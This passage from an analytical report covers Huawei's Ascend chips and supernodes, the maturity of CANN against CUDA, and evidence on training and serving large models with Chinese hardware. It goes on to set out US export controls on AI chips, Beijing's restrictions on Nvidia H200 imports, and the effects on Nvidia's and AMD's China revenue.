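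The 950DT may match the B300 in decode performance per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT costs $20,000 and the B300 costs $40,000, and at those prices both chips provide 0.2 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth per dollar. The B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit compute per dollar.

Not every 950 meets the specification in the table. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) found many variants with different core counts and memory capacities. Only some of the dies and memory stacks reach the target, so Huawei pairs weaker dies with weaker memory and sells them as separate versions. The 950PR they tested drew 203 watts when idle.

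Huawei's next chip should improve most in memory. The Ascend 960DT, due in the first quarter of 2027, will have 288 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes per second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That would exceed the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300, but Nvidia's Rubin generation already reaches 22 terabytes per second.

### Making up for weak chips with more of them

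Huawei mainly tries to compensate for its slower chips by joining them into systems called supernodes. Eric Xu said in 2025 that joining less advanced chips lets Huawei compete with Nvidia at the level of whole systems, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*.

The best-documented example is the CloudMatrix 384, which contains 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks. Its Nvidia counterpart, the GB200 NVL72, has 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. The power figures below are SemiAnalysis estimates from 2025.

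| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 times |
| 16-bit speed | 300 P | 180 P | 1.7 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 times |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 times |
| Power per P | 1.86 kW | 0.81 kW | 2.3 times |

Huawei's system is faster overall, but it uses 2.3 times as much electricity for the same computing. The 145-kilowatt figure for Nvidia's system is reasonable. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) puts a B200's total demand, including cooling and other data center overhead, at 2.17 kilowatts, or 156 kilowatts for 72 chips.

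The extra electricity costs little in China. Nvidia hardware with the same 300 petaflops would draw about 242 kilowatts, 317 fewer than the CloudMatrix. At 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the difference adds 1.1 million yuan a year, or about 2,900 yuan per chip, compared with the roughly 570,000 yuan per chip that China Mobile paid for complete systems. The larger problem is finding a site with enough power.

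A supernode helps because its chips can share a large model. In a mixture-of-experts model, an operator can give each chip a few experts, so each chip stores less of the model and has more memory for users' conversations. The links between chips then carry many small messages between experts. In the CloudMatrix, all the chips can send data to one another at the same time, at about 0.4 terabytes per second each. Nvidia's chips can send 0.9 terabytes per second within a rack, but 0.1 to chips outside it.

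Larger Huawei systems can't offer the same guarantee. The planned Atlas 950 connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a supernode of 8,192 chips. Each chip can send 1 terabyte per second into the network, but messages between distant chips pass through shared links that may be congested. Epoch AI says Huawei hasn't published measurements of the speed between distant chips.

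Dong Jing (2026) reported in *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布* that the version Huawei displayed in July had 1,024 chips and 1 EFLOPS of 8-bit computing power. That is about three times the computing power of a rack of 72 B300s, with 14 times as many chips. Converge Digest reported Huawei's claim that the full 8,192-chip system has 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144. The claim fits the published specifications, but the Nvidia rack holds 72 Rubin chips (the 144 in its name refers to dies), so Huawei would use 114 times as many chips. At 8-bit precision, it takes between four and five 950DTs to match a B300 and about 17 to match a Rubin.

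These chips need a lot of networking equipment, which uses power and breaks down. Huawei's Atlas 960E, with 4,096 chips, would have needed 48,000 ordinary optical modules. Huawei used 5,500 of its own optical engines instead, which saves more than 550 kilowatts and doubles the time between faults, according to newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), a reposted company release. That saving works out to about 134 watts per chip.

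Customers are buying these systems. Huawei said in September that it had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes with the Ascend 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Dong gives the same number for the Ascend 950. TechNode's version is more likely to be correct, because 1,000 CloudMatrix systems would contain 384,000 chips, which is within the 653,000 910Cs that Huawei made in 2025.

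### CUDA and CANN

CUDA is the software that developers use to program Nvidia's chips. It includes a programming language, compilers and a large collection of kernels. Kernels are small programs that each do one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, as fast as the chip allows. Most AI developers work in PyTorch, a free toolkit that calls the right kernels for them, so they never write their own. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, so other people have already found and fixed most of the problems a developer is likely to meet.

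Huawei introduced CANN, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, in 2018 and began to make it open source in August 2025. CANN has its own kernels, a compiler and software for communication between chips, and an adapter connects it to PyTorch. A program is easy to move from CUDA to CANN if CANN has a good kernel for every operation the program uses. Otherwise the program may run slowly, crash or give wrong answers.

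Small, ordinary jobs can require only minor software changes. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), researchers used eight Ascend 910Bs to train a 7-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly. They had to turn off one of PyTorch's compilers, avoid splitting the model across chips and change how it stored earlier tokens. The trained model solved 94.69% of a standard set of school math problems, about as many as before.

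Newer and more complicated models are harder to move to Chinese chips. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a version that also reads images, on 16 Ascend 910s. Getting both to work took twelve patches to Huawei's software. One bug silently corrupted the output when the model was split between two groups of chips. Under heavy load, chips sometimes failed with uninformative error codes, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it if it had failed. The text model's total output peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests and fell when more were added.

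Both services eventually gave correct results, and the image model scored at least as well as the original on two standard tests. Yu concludes that engineering work, rather than hardware, accounts for most of the cost of ownership, but doesn't report how many hours the work took. The study covers only one machine, one version of the software, and models chosen from the kind that is hardest to support.

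This cost matters less for larger projects. Suppose moving a model takes ten engineers three months at 100,000 yuan a month each, or 3 million yuan in total. That would add a third to the hardware bill for a company with 16 chips at 570,000 yuan each, but only about 0.05% for a developer with 10,000 chips. A national network could spread the cost further if its operators adapted popular models once and let every customer use them.

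DeepSeek is starting to support Huawei's chips as soon as it releases a model. On the day V3 and R1 came out, they ran only on CUDA, Nvidia's software. Shan and colleagues found that V4 worked from the start on both CUDA and CANN, Huawei's equivalent, while AMD's software produced only one or two tokens per second for each user. AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times faster within a month, so early results can become outdated quickly. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek also released versions of several of its software libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI judges that CANN is still years behind CUDA overall, but the gap is much smaller for models that Huawei and DeepSeek adapt themselves.

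### Training large models

DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips after it failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, according to Epoch AI. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has publicly explained what went wrong.

Huawei had more success with its own model. Its paper *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training a 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascend chips and reports results comparable to those of DeepSeek's R1. The chips ran at 30% of their rated speed. Huawei's researchers chose the model's dimensions by simulating how different designs would run on the hardware. A developer who has already designed a model for Nvidia chips would have to redesign it to get the same benefit.

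The 30% is higher than what *Beam Model Technical Report* reports for B300s, which is 21% in steady operation and 18% including restarts. But a slower chip is easier to keep busy. At 21%, a B300 does about 0.47 P of useful work. A 950DT at 30% would do 0.15 P, less than a third as much, and would have to run at about 96% of its rated speed to match the B300. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained different models.

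According to a Shenzhen government announcement, a Huawei-led team also post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training adjusts a finished model to follow instructions or reason better, and usually takes far less computing than the original training. The team updated every parameter, which requires about 26 terabytes of memory at a typical 16 bytes per parameter. The chips had 128 terabytes in total. The project is good evidence that Ascends can handle a very large model, but weaker evidence that they can run for months without serious trouble.

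Developers outside Huawei have trained smaller models entirely on Chinese hardware. In January 2026, for example, the Beijing company Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator with about 16 billion parameters that it trained only on Huawei's Ascend chips.

At a briefing on July 31, Jiang Yi of the NDRC said that China's first AI cluster with 100,000 domestic chips had gone into use. The financial portal 金融界 reported on the briefing but didn't give the cluster's location or the maker of its chips. The cluster is probably the Zhengzhou node, which opened the same month, although Jiang put the number of domestic chips there at 60,000.

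If each chip had a peak speed of 0.5 petaflops and sustained 30% of that, 100,000 of them would deliver 15 exaflops, enough to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in about five days. But keeping a cluster of this size running is much harder. If each chip failed once in five years, a cluster of 6,000 would have a failure about every seven hours, and one of 100,000 would have a failure about every 26 minutes. Each failure can stop the whole job until engineers or software replace the chip and reload the last saved copy of the model. The 45,000-chip simulation at Zhengzhou doesn't show whether the cluster can train a leading language model.

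### Serving users

The evidence for inference is much stronger. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports a test in which Huawei and its partners ran DeepSeek-R1 on a CloudMatrix. Output depended heavily on how long users waited for each token, so a figure for tokens per second means little without the response time. With a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second, enough for about 97 users at 20 tokens per second each. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens per second, enough for about eight users.

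DeepSeek published results from its commercial service on December 1, 2026, along with the software that runs it. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that over two hours, V4.1 Flash began its answers after a median of 277 milliseconds and then produced about 138 tokens per second for each user. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) says the service used 950DTs. The requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, but the service had stored most of that text from earlier requests and didn't have to process it again, so new text of the same length would take longer.

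中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) reports that each chip earned 117.9 yuan an hour. At that rate, a chip that cost 570,000 yuan would earn back its price in about 200 days of nonstop work. Payback would actually take longer, because demand falls at night and DeepSeek has other costs. Still, these results come from paying customers, so they are better evidence than a laboratory test.

The same article reports that DeepSeek's kernel for one step of the model reaches 98.5% of the hardware's peak. This shows how well experts can tune an Ascend, but a whole model also includes many less efficient steps.

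MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reports that each 950DT produces 1,589 tokens per second with its M4 model, as many as an Nvidia GB300 does with competing models (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). But the two chips ran different models, and a fair test would run M4 on both. MiniMax designed M4 to move stored conversation data onto ordinary solid-state drives, which saves scarce memory. If M4 also needs less work per token than its rivals, it could match them on a much slower chip.

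There is little evidence of how well other Chinese brands' chips perform. Global Times says 2,000 Moore Threads S5000 chips in Wuxi are running close to full capacity, which indicates demand but not how fast the chips are.

Analysts quoted by 中财网 expect Chinese developers to use Ascend chips for inference and keep Nvidia chips for training. That split also makes sense for the national network, because moving customer traffic to domestic chips would free the Nvidia chips already in China for work that is harder to move.

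### Are Chinese chips five to ten years behind?

Tom's Hardware reported in its June article on the data center plan that Chinese chip executives had conceded a gap of five to ten years in AI data center chips. It didn't name the executives or say how they measured the gap.

For finished chips, four years is a better estimate of the lag. Huawei's 950DT has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei's Ascend 970, planned for late 2028, would be its first chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024. The four-year estimate may slightly understate the lag, because it compares specifications and Nvidia's software usually gets more performance out of its chips.

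The executives' range fits manufacturing better, and an executive who runs a factory could reasonably say ten years. SMIC's newest process is about as dense as one that TSMC introduced in 2020, and half as dense as the one Nvidia uses for Rubin. China is also years away from making its own EUV machines.

For inference, the practical gap is smaller than either estimate suggests, because DeepSeek can already run a competitive service on Chinese chips. The gap in training may be shrinking too. Shan and Patel predict that DeepSeek will probably rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. To do that, it would almost certainly have to train its models on Huawei's chips, which it failed to do with R2.

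## Is the plan a response to US export controls?

US export controls explain some parts of the plan better than others. They are the most likely reason for the 80% domestic share, and they gave planners a stronger motive to pool the machines China already has. But the network began as a regional and energy project, months before Washington restricted AI chips. China has also been able to import Nvidia's H200 legally since January 2026, but Beijing has kept most of those chips out.

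### Four years of US rules

Export controls require companies to get a government license before they ship certain goods. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and decides on applications. It refuses nearly all applications subject to a "presumption of denial", but those subject to "case-by-case review" have a real chance of approval. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including those TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan.

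The bureau rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bits used for each number. The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

| Date | US decision | Best Nvidia AI chip China could then buy legally |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | License requirement for fast AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment | H800 |
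| October 2023 | Stricter chip limits | H20 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | H20 |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20 | None of this type |
| July and August 2025 | Licenses for the H20, in return for 15% of revenue | H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses for the H200, with a 25% payment | H200 |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips in foreign data centers | H200 |

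The October 2022 rule left a gap because it required a license only for chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links but nearly the same arithmetic speed as its best chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test and added a limit on computing power per square millimeter, so that buyers couldn't just combine many small chips. Nvidia then offered the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. It was still useful for inference because its memory is almost as fast as the H200's.

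The 2022 rule also restricted equipment for factories that make advanced processors and memory, and it barred Americans from helping those factories without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory sold separately from a processor and to 24 more types of equipment. The bureau added 140 organizations to its trade blacklist at the same time.

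In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a license, which stopped sales. It changed course in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales to China. By then Chinese regulators were questioning Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraging companies from buying it. Chinese companies that relied on the chip therefore faced obstacles from both governments within about five months.

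### The H200 license and the 25% payment

President Trump cleared the H200 for sale to approved Chinese customers in December 2025. The detailed rule appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports that meet several conditions:

- The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, does not.
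- Shipments of the product to China and Macau can't exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.
- The exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

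The volume limit would have mattered if Beijing had let in all the chips Chinese companies wanted. Asia Times, citing Reuters, reported that these companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. To ship 2 million to China under the limit, Nvidia would have had to ship 4 million in the United States.

The 25% payment is a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The new review policy applies only to exports from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through the country first. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government collects the money when the chips enter.

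By May 2026, Washington had approved about 10 Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips. Each could buy up to 75,000, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Allow NVIDIA H200 Imports* (2026), which cites CNBC. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) gives a limit of 100,000 per buyer. The total US allowance was therefore roughly 750,000 to 1 million chips.

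### The rule of November 16, 2026

A Chinese company could still use chips it wasn't allowed to import by renting them in a foreign data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this. The bureau filed the rule on November 16, and it took effect on November 19.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced AI chips to any data center in the world that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau will review applications case by case. The requirement also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. Data centers that already serve them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

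Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of 12 million, at one data center or across several that work as one. That corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s,

or about 330 B200s. At 16-bit precision it is 0.75 EFLOPS, enough to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in about seven and a half months at 40% of the rated speed. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough for modest projects, but not for leading models. The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, so ByteDance could keep using foreign data centers for that part of its business.

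The rule has three other parts:

- Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.
- Chip factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that a customer's advanced chip falls outside the controls.
- The bureau formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that it had never enforced.

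The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule aims to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. Tao and Chi (2026) report in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* that China's Commerce Ministry objected, saying Washington had departed from an understanding between the two presidents.

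The November rule can't have prompted a plan that Bloomberg reported in June. But the rule could increase demand for the plan's data centers, because Chinese companies that lose access to computing abroad will have to look for it in China.

### The case that controls shaped the plan

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina, argues that the controls are pushing Beijing to get more work out of the hardware it already has. Schaefer points to three policies in the 15th Five-Year Plan: a national network that sends computing jobs to underused sites, tighter control over where local governments build, and a shift from organizations' own servers to public cloud services. Schaefer says officials can do little to speed up the engineering progress that better chips now depend on, but they can directly change how data centers operate.

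If a data center uses only 30% of its chips, raising that to 60% adds as much computing as buying a second set of chips and using 30% of those too. A country that can buy all the chips it wants has less need to raise utilization.

The timing is also consistent with a response to US export controls. The NDRC shifted its emphasis from choosing data center sites to connecting them in December 2023, two months after the US tightened its chip limits. But many data centers in western China were partly idle, which would have given planners a reason to connect them even if China could have bought unlimited Nvidia chips.

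Official language also changed after the controls. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in the same DigiChina forum that the previous five-year plan, drafted before the main controls, treated chips and AI as part of ordinary industrial upgrading. The new plan puts much more emphasis on overcoming bottlenecks and keeping control of critical technologies. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute links the computing network to Beijing's wish for "self-reliant, controllable" inputs for AI. Chorzempa also counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, compared with six in the last one, but ChatGPT came out between the two plans, so the increase is weak evidence of a response to export controls.

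Nvidia's former position in China is stronger evidence. TrendForce, again citing CNBC, reports that the company had about 95% of China's high-end AI chip market before the US tightened its controls. Chinese leaders had wanted technological independence for years, yet they let one American company supply almost the whole market. They began to restrict purchases of Nvidia's AI chips only after Washington had shown that it could cut off the supply. This is partly because Chinese alternatives were weak before 2022. But Chinese chips were still well behind Nvidia's in late 2026, and Beijing was pushing companies to use them anyway.

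### The case for older and broader motives

The NDRC issued guidance on a national system of data centers in December 2020 and a plan for regional hubs in May 2021. East Data, West Computing followed in February 2022, eight months before the first US rule on AI chips. Cheaper land and power, which were unrelated to US controls, attracted planners to the western provinces, and the project would also bring investment to these poorer areas.

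China's effort to make its own chips is older still. In 2014 the government set up the Big Fund to invest in the chip industry, and a year later its Made in China 2025 program set goals for replacing foreign technology. Policies from the years just before 2022 are weaker evidence of an independent motive, because the United States had already restricted several Chinese companies, including Huawei, which lost access to TSMC's factories in 2020.

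The Six Networks program also has economic aims. Investment in buildings, equipment and other fixed assets in China fell in 2025, the first annual decline in decades, so officials had good reason to look for large projects. Five of the six networks have little to do with AI chips, and the NDRC expects more investment in underground pipes than in computing. A government concerned only with chip controls would have no reason to put pipes and computing in the same program.

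Beijing's purchasing rules also don't closely follow US policy. Reuters reported the guidance against foreign AI chips in state-funded data centers in November 2025, after Washington had allowed H20 sales again. Bloomberg reported the 80% quota in June 2026, five months after the H200 rule. If Beijing were only responding to each new restriction, it should have relaxed its rules when Washington relaxed its controls. More likely, Chinese officials concluded from the repeated changes in US policy that they couldn't rely on any US license for long.

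Without the controls, China would probably still have built a connected national network, since it had already started, but it would probably have used Nvidia chips for much of it. The controls therefore have most to do with the plan's 80% domestic share, which no published document confirms.

### What Beijing did with the H200

From January 2026 Beijing could choose between domestic chips and a better foreign one, Nvidia's H200, which it mostly refused at first. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) says that officials told companies to pause orders while they considered how to protect Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *China expected to approve H200 imports in early 2026, report claims* describes another option, which would have required buyers to purchase Chinese chips as well. Customs officials told shipping agents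 that H200s couldn't enter the country, according to a Reuters story in Business Recorder.

On January 28 Beijing seemed to change its mind. TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026) reports that Beijing approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) described this as a sign of better relations before Trump's planned April visit.

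The approval led to few deliveries of H200 chips. Nvidia had delivered none by May, when Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported the US licenses. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the export control bureau, told Congress that "very few" had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong. Slow US licensing may explain some of the delay before May, but it can't easily explain why deliveries stayed low afterward.

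In July Beijing offered companies a smaller allowance of Nvidia H200s. Companies would have to state how many they wanted and why, and total approvals might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). TrendForce says this was less than half of what companies had requested, and that they could use the chips only for training. Officials directed them toward Chinese processors for inference. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) expected the imports to ease a training bottleneck temporarily without changing the goal of self-sufficiency.

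Citing the Financial Times, Moon (2026) reports in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* that the two companies had each received 10,000 H200s by August. James adds that most of each company's US allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November, the Reuters story *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each and that about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment.

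If five companies received 10,000 chips each, they gained about 50 EFLOPS, or 2% of China's capacity in June. The chips in Hong Kong would provide

600,000 × 0.00099 ≈ 594 EFLOPS,

more than a quarter of that capacity and about two-thirds of the computing power Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 output. Beijing was willing to forgo all of this during a chip shortage.

The figure of 600,000 may be too high. It comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter ending October 25, or fewer than 100,000 chips at $25,000 each. Nvidia may not have counted the rest as sales yet, or some may have reached Hong Kong through other channels. But even 100,000 waiting chips would be twice as many as the five companies in the example received, and Reuters' sources agreed that Beijing had not approved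 large imports.

Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. By late October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. That is 750,000 yuan per chip, more than China Mobile paid per chip for complete systems with domestic processors. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that the three companies also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that complies with US rules. Stan (2026) writes in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of those orders. The preference for domestic chips is therefore mainly the government's. Officials want Chinese chips for inference, where they work well, but accept some foreign ones for training.

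Beijing may have other reasons to limit the H200. The Straits Times mentions cybersecurity concerns, and the January approval may have been a diplomatic gesture. Officials may also fear that companies would build their software around a chip that Washington could cut off again. In that case, the preference for domestic chips would be partly a result of US controls. The H200 episode shows what Beijing wants after four years of restrictions, so it isn't evidence of what Beijing would have chosen without them.

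### Do the controls backfire?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, was the best-known critic of the controls. In May 2025 he called them a failure. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50%, and that the controls had given Chinese competitors more motivation and government support. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has argued for selling China somewhat older American chips, which would take customers from Huawei and keep Chinese developers on American technology.

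Later market data fit part of their argument. Nvidia's share of Chinese AI chip shipments fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, according to IDC, and DeepSeek's new models now support Huawei's software at release. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecom expert quoted by Tao and Chi, expects this shift to last. He says Nvidia could face stronger competition in China as more developers adapt their programs to domestic chips, even if Washington later eases its rules.

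Supporters of the controls look at how much computing power China can obtain. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI developer Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions of advanced chips. Chris McGuire of the CFR made a similar case later that year, arguing that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that Washington should keep the restrictions. (Huang and Amodei both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants to sell chips in China and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.)

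The best evidence that the controls matter comes from Huawei's products. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make more than twice as many Ascend 950PRs as 950DTs in 2026. The 950DT differs mainly in having faster memory, so with enough high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could turn many of the 950PR dies into 950DTs. In this case, the December 2024 memory rule seems to limit China more than any rule on finished processors.

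Both sides can be right about the numbers they emphasize. Suppose that China would buy 2.7 million Nvidia chips and 300,000 Chinese ones without controls, but gets 500,000 from Nvidia and 1 million from Chinese companies with them. Chinese chipmakers then sell more than three times as many chips, as the critics warn, but the country has half as many in total. Whether Washington should count that as a success depends on how quickly Chinese production grows afterward.

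The two sides also have different controls in mind. Bans on finished chips give Huawei customers it might otherwise lose to Nvidia, while limits on equipment and memory restrict how many chips Huawei can make. Washington could allow H200 sales and still restrict equipment, and it largely did so from January to November 2026. Beijing's response is a problem for Sacks's strategy, because American chips can't keep Chinese developers on American technology if Beijing won't let the chips in. Sacks acknowledged part of this problem in December 2025, when he told Bloomberg that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence.

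Smuggling also weakens the case for the controls, because every chip that gets through reduces their effect. The Decoder reports that Taiwan made its first arrests of suspected AI chip smugglers in May 2026, in a case that may involve Nvidia servers sent to Hong Kong through Japan. Prosecutors could charge the suspects only with document fraud, because exporting such chips to China without permission was not a crime in Taiwan.

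Several developments would help to settle the dispute:

| Observation | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Beijing admits large numbers of licensed chips, and developers return to Nvidia's software | Selling chips preserves American influence |
| Beijing keeps refusing licensed chips | Easing chip controls would gain Washington little |
| Huawei's output stalls after its foreign memory runs out | Memory and equipment limits work |
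| CXMT reaches a yield near SK Hynix's 70%, using mostly Chinese equipment | The limits only delay Chinese production |
| Huawei begins to export AI chips in large numbers | The controls have helped create a global competitor |

In late 2026, the available evidence favored supporters of export limits on memory and equipment. CXMT still had low yields, and Huawei could barely meet demand even inside China. Huawei's output in 2027 will be a better test, because that should be its first full year without stockpiled foreign memory.

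## What does the plan cost Nvidia and AMD?

The plan would cost Nvidia and AMD little, because US and Chinese restrictions had already taken most of their AI chip sales in China. If foreign companies won 20% of the plan's chip budget, they would receive about $1.5 billion a quarter, or 1.3% of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue. Nvidia probably has more to lose in its business with Chinese technology companies outside the plan, which buy and rent its chips for data centers abroad.

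### How much Nvidia still sold

Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2026 covers most of calendar 2025. The annual figures below come from *Segment Information* in Nvidia's annual report, and the half-year figure comes from one of its quarterly reports.

| Period | Revenue from customers based in China or Hong Kong | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
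| Fiscal 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Fiscal 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| First half of fiscal 2027 (to July 2026) | $12.4 billion | 7% |

For fiscal 2023, most of which came before the first US controls, Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* puts Nvidia's China revenue at $5.8 billion, about 21% of the total. Nvidia sorted customers by billing address at the time, so that figure isn't comparable with those based on customers' headquarters. By billing address, China revenue was $17.1 billion in fiscal 2025, or 13% of the total. Nvidia's China sales nearly tripled in dollars in the first years of the controls, but its sales elsewhere grew faster.

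Knowing where a customer is headquartered also tells us little about where the chips go. Between February and April 2026, Nvidia shipped no Hopper data center chips (the generation that includes the H200) to China, compared with $4.6 billion a year earlier, but it still had $4.55 billion in revenue from customers based there. In the following quarter, revenue from those customers was $7.9 billion, while Hopper shipments to China were less than 1% of data center revenue, or under $0.9 billion. At least $11.5 billion of the half-year total therefore came from other products or other destinations. Nvidia doesn't break down this amount, which probably includes chips for Chinese companies' data centers abroad, gaming and workstation cards, and parts for server makers such as Lenovo that sell worldwide.

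Nvidia's share of the Chinese market also fell sharply. It had about 95% of the high-end AI chip market before the controls tightened. By IDC's count of all AI chips shipped, it had 55% in 2025 and 34% in the first half of 2026. TrendForce, which measures the AI server market, expects the combined share of Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers to drop from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, Deng reports. The share of Chinese chip suppliers would rise from 46% to 56%, and that of chips Chinese internet companies design for themselves from 20% to 23%.

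### AMD's MI308

AMD had much less AI business in China than Nvidia. Its total revenue from China was about $5.2 billion in 2022 and $6.2 billion in 2024, or 22% and 24% of sales, according to its annual reports, but most of that came from processors for PCs, servers and other products that the AI chip controls don't cover. According to IDC, Chinese suppliers accounted for 41% of AI chip shipments in China in 2025 and Nvidia for 55%. AMD and all other suppliers shared the remaining 4%, or about 160,000 chips.

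AMD designed its AI chip for China, the MI308, to stay within earlier US limits. When Washington required a license for the chip in April 2025, AMD had to write off inventory. AMD reported that it recovered about $360 million of the write-off in the fourth quarter and ended the year with a net charge of about $440 million, so the original charges were about $800 million.

AMD had no MI308 revenue from China in the third quarter of 2025 (AMD, 2025). In November, its chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company had received some licenses but was still assessing demand, TrendForce reported. AMD then sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the fourth quarter, but forecast only about $100 million for the first quarter of 2026.

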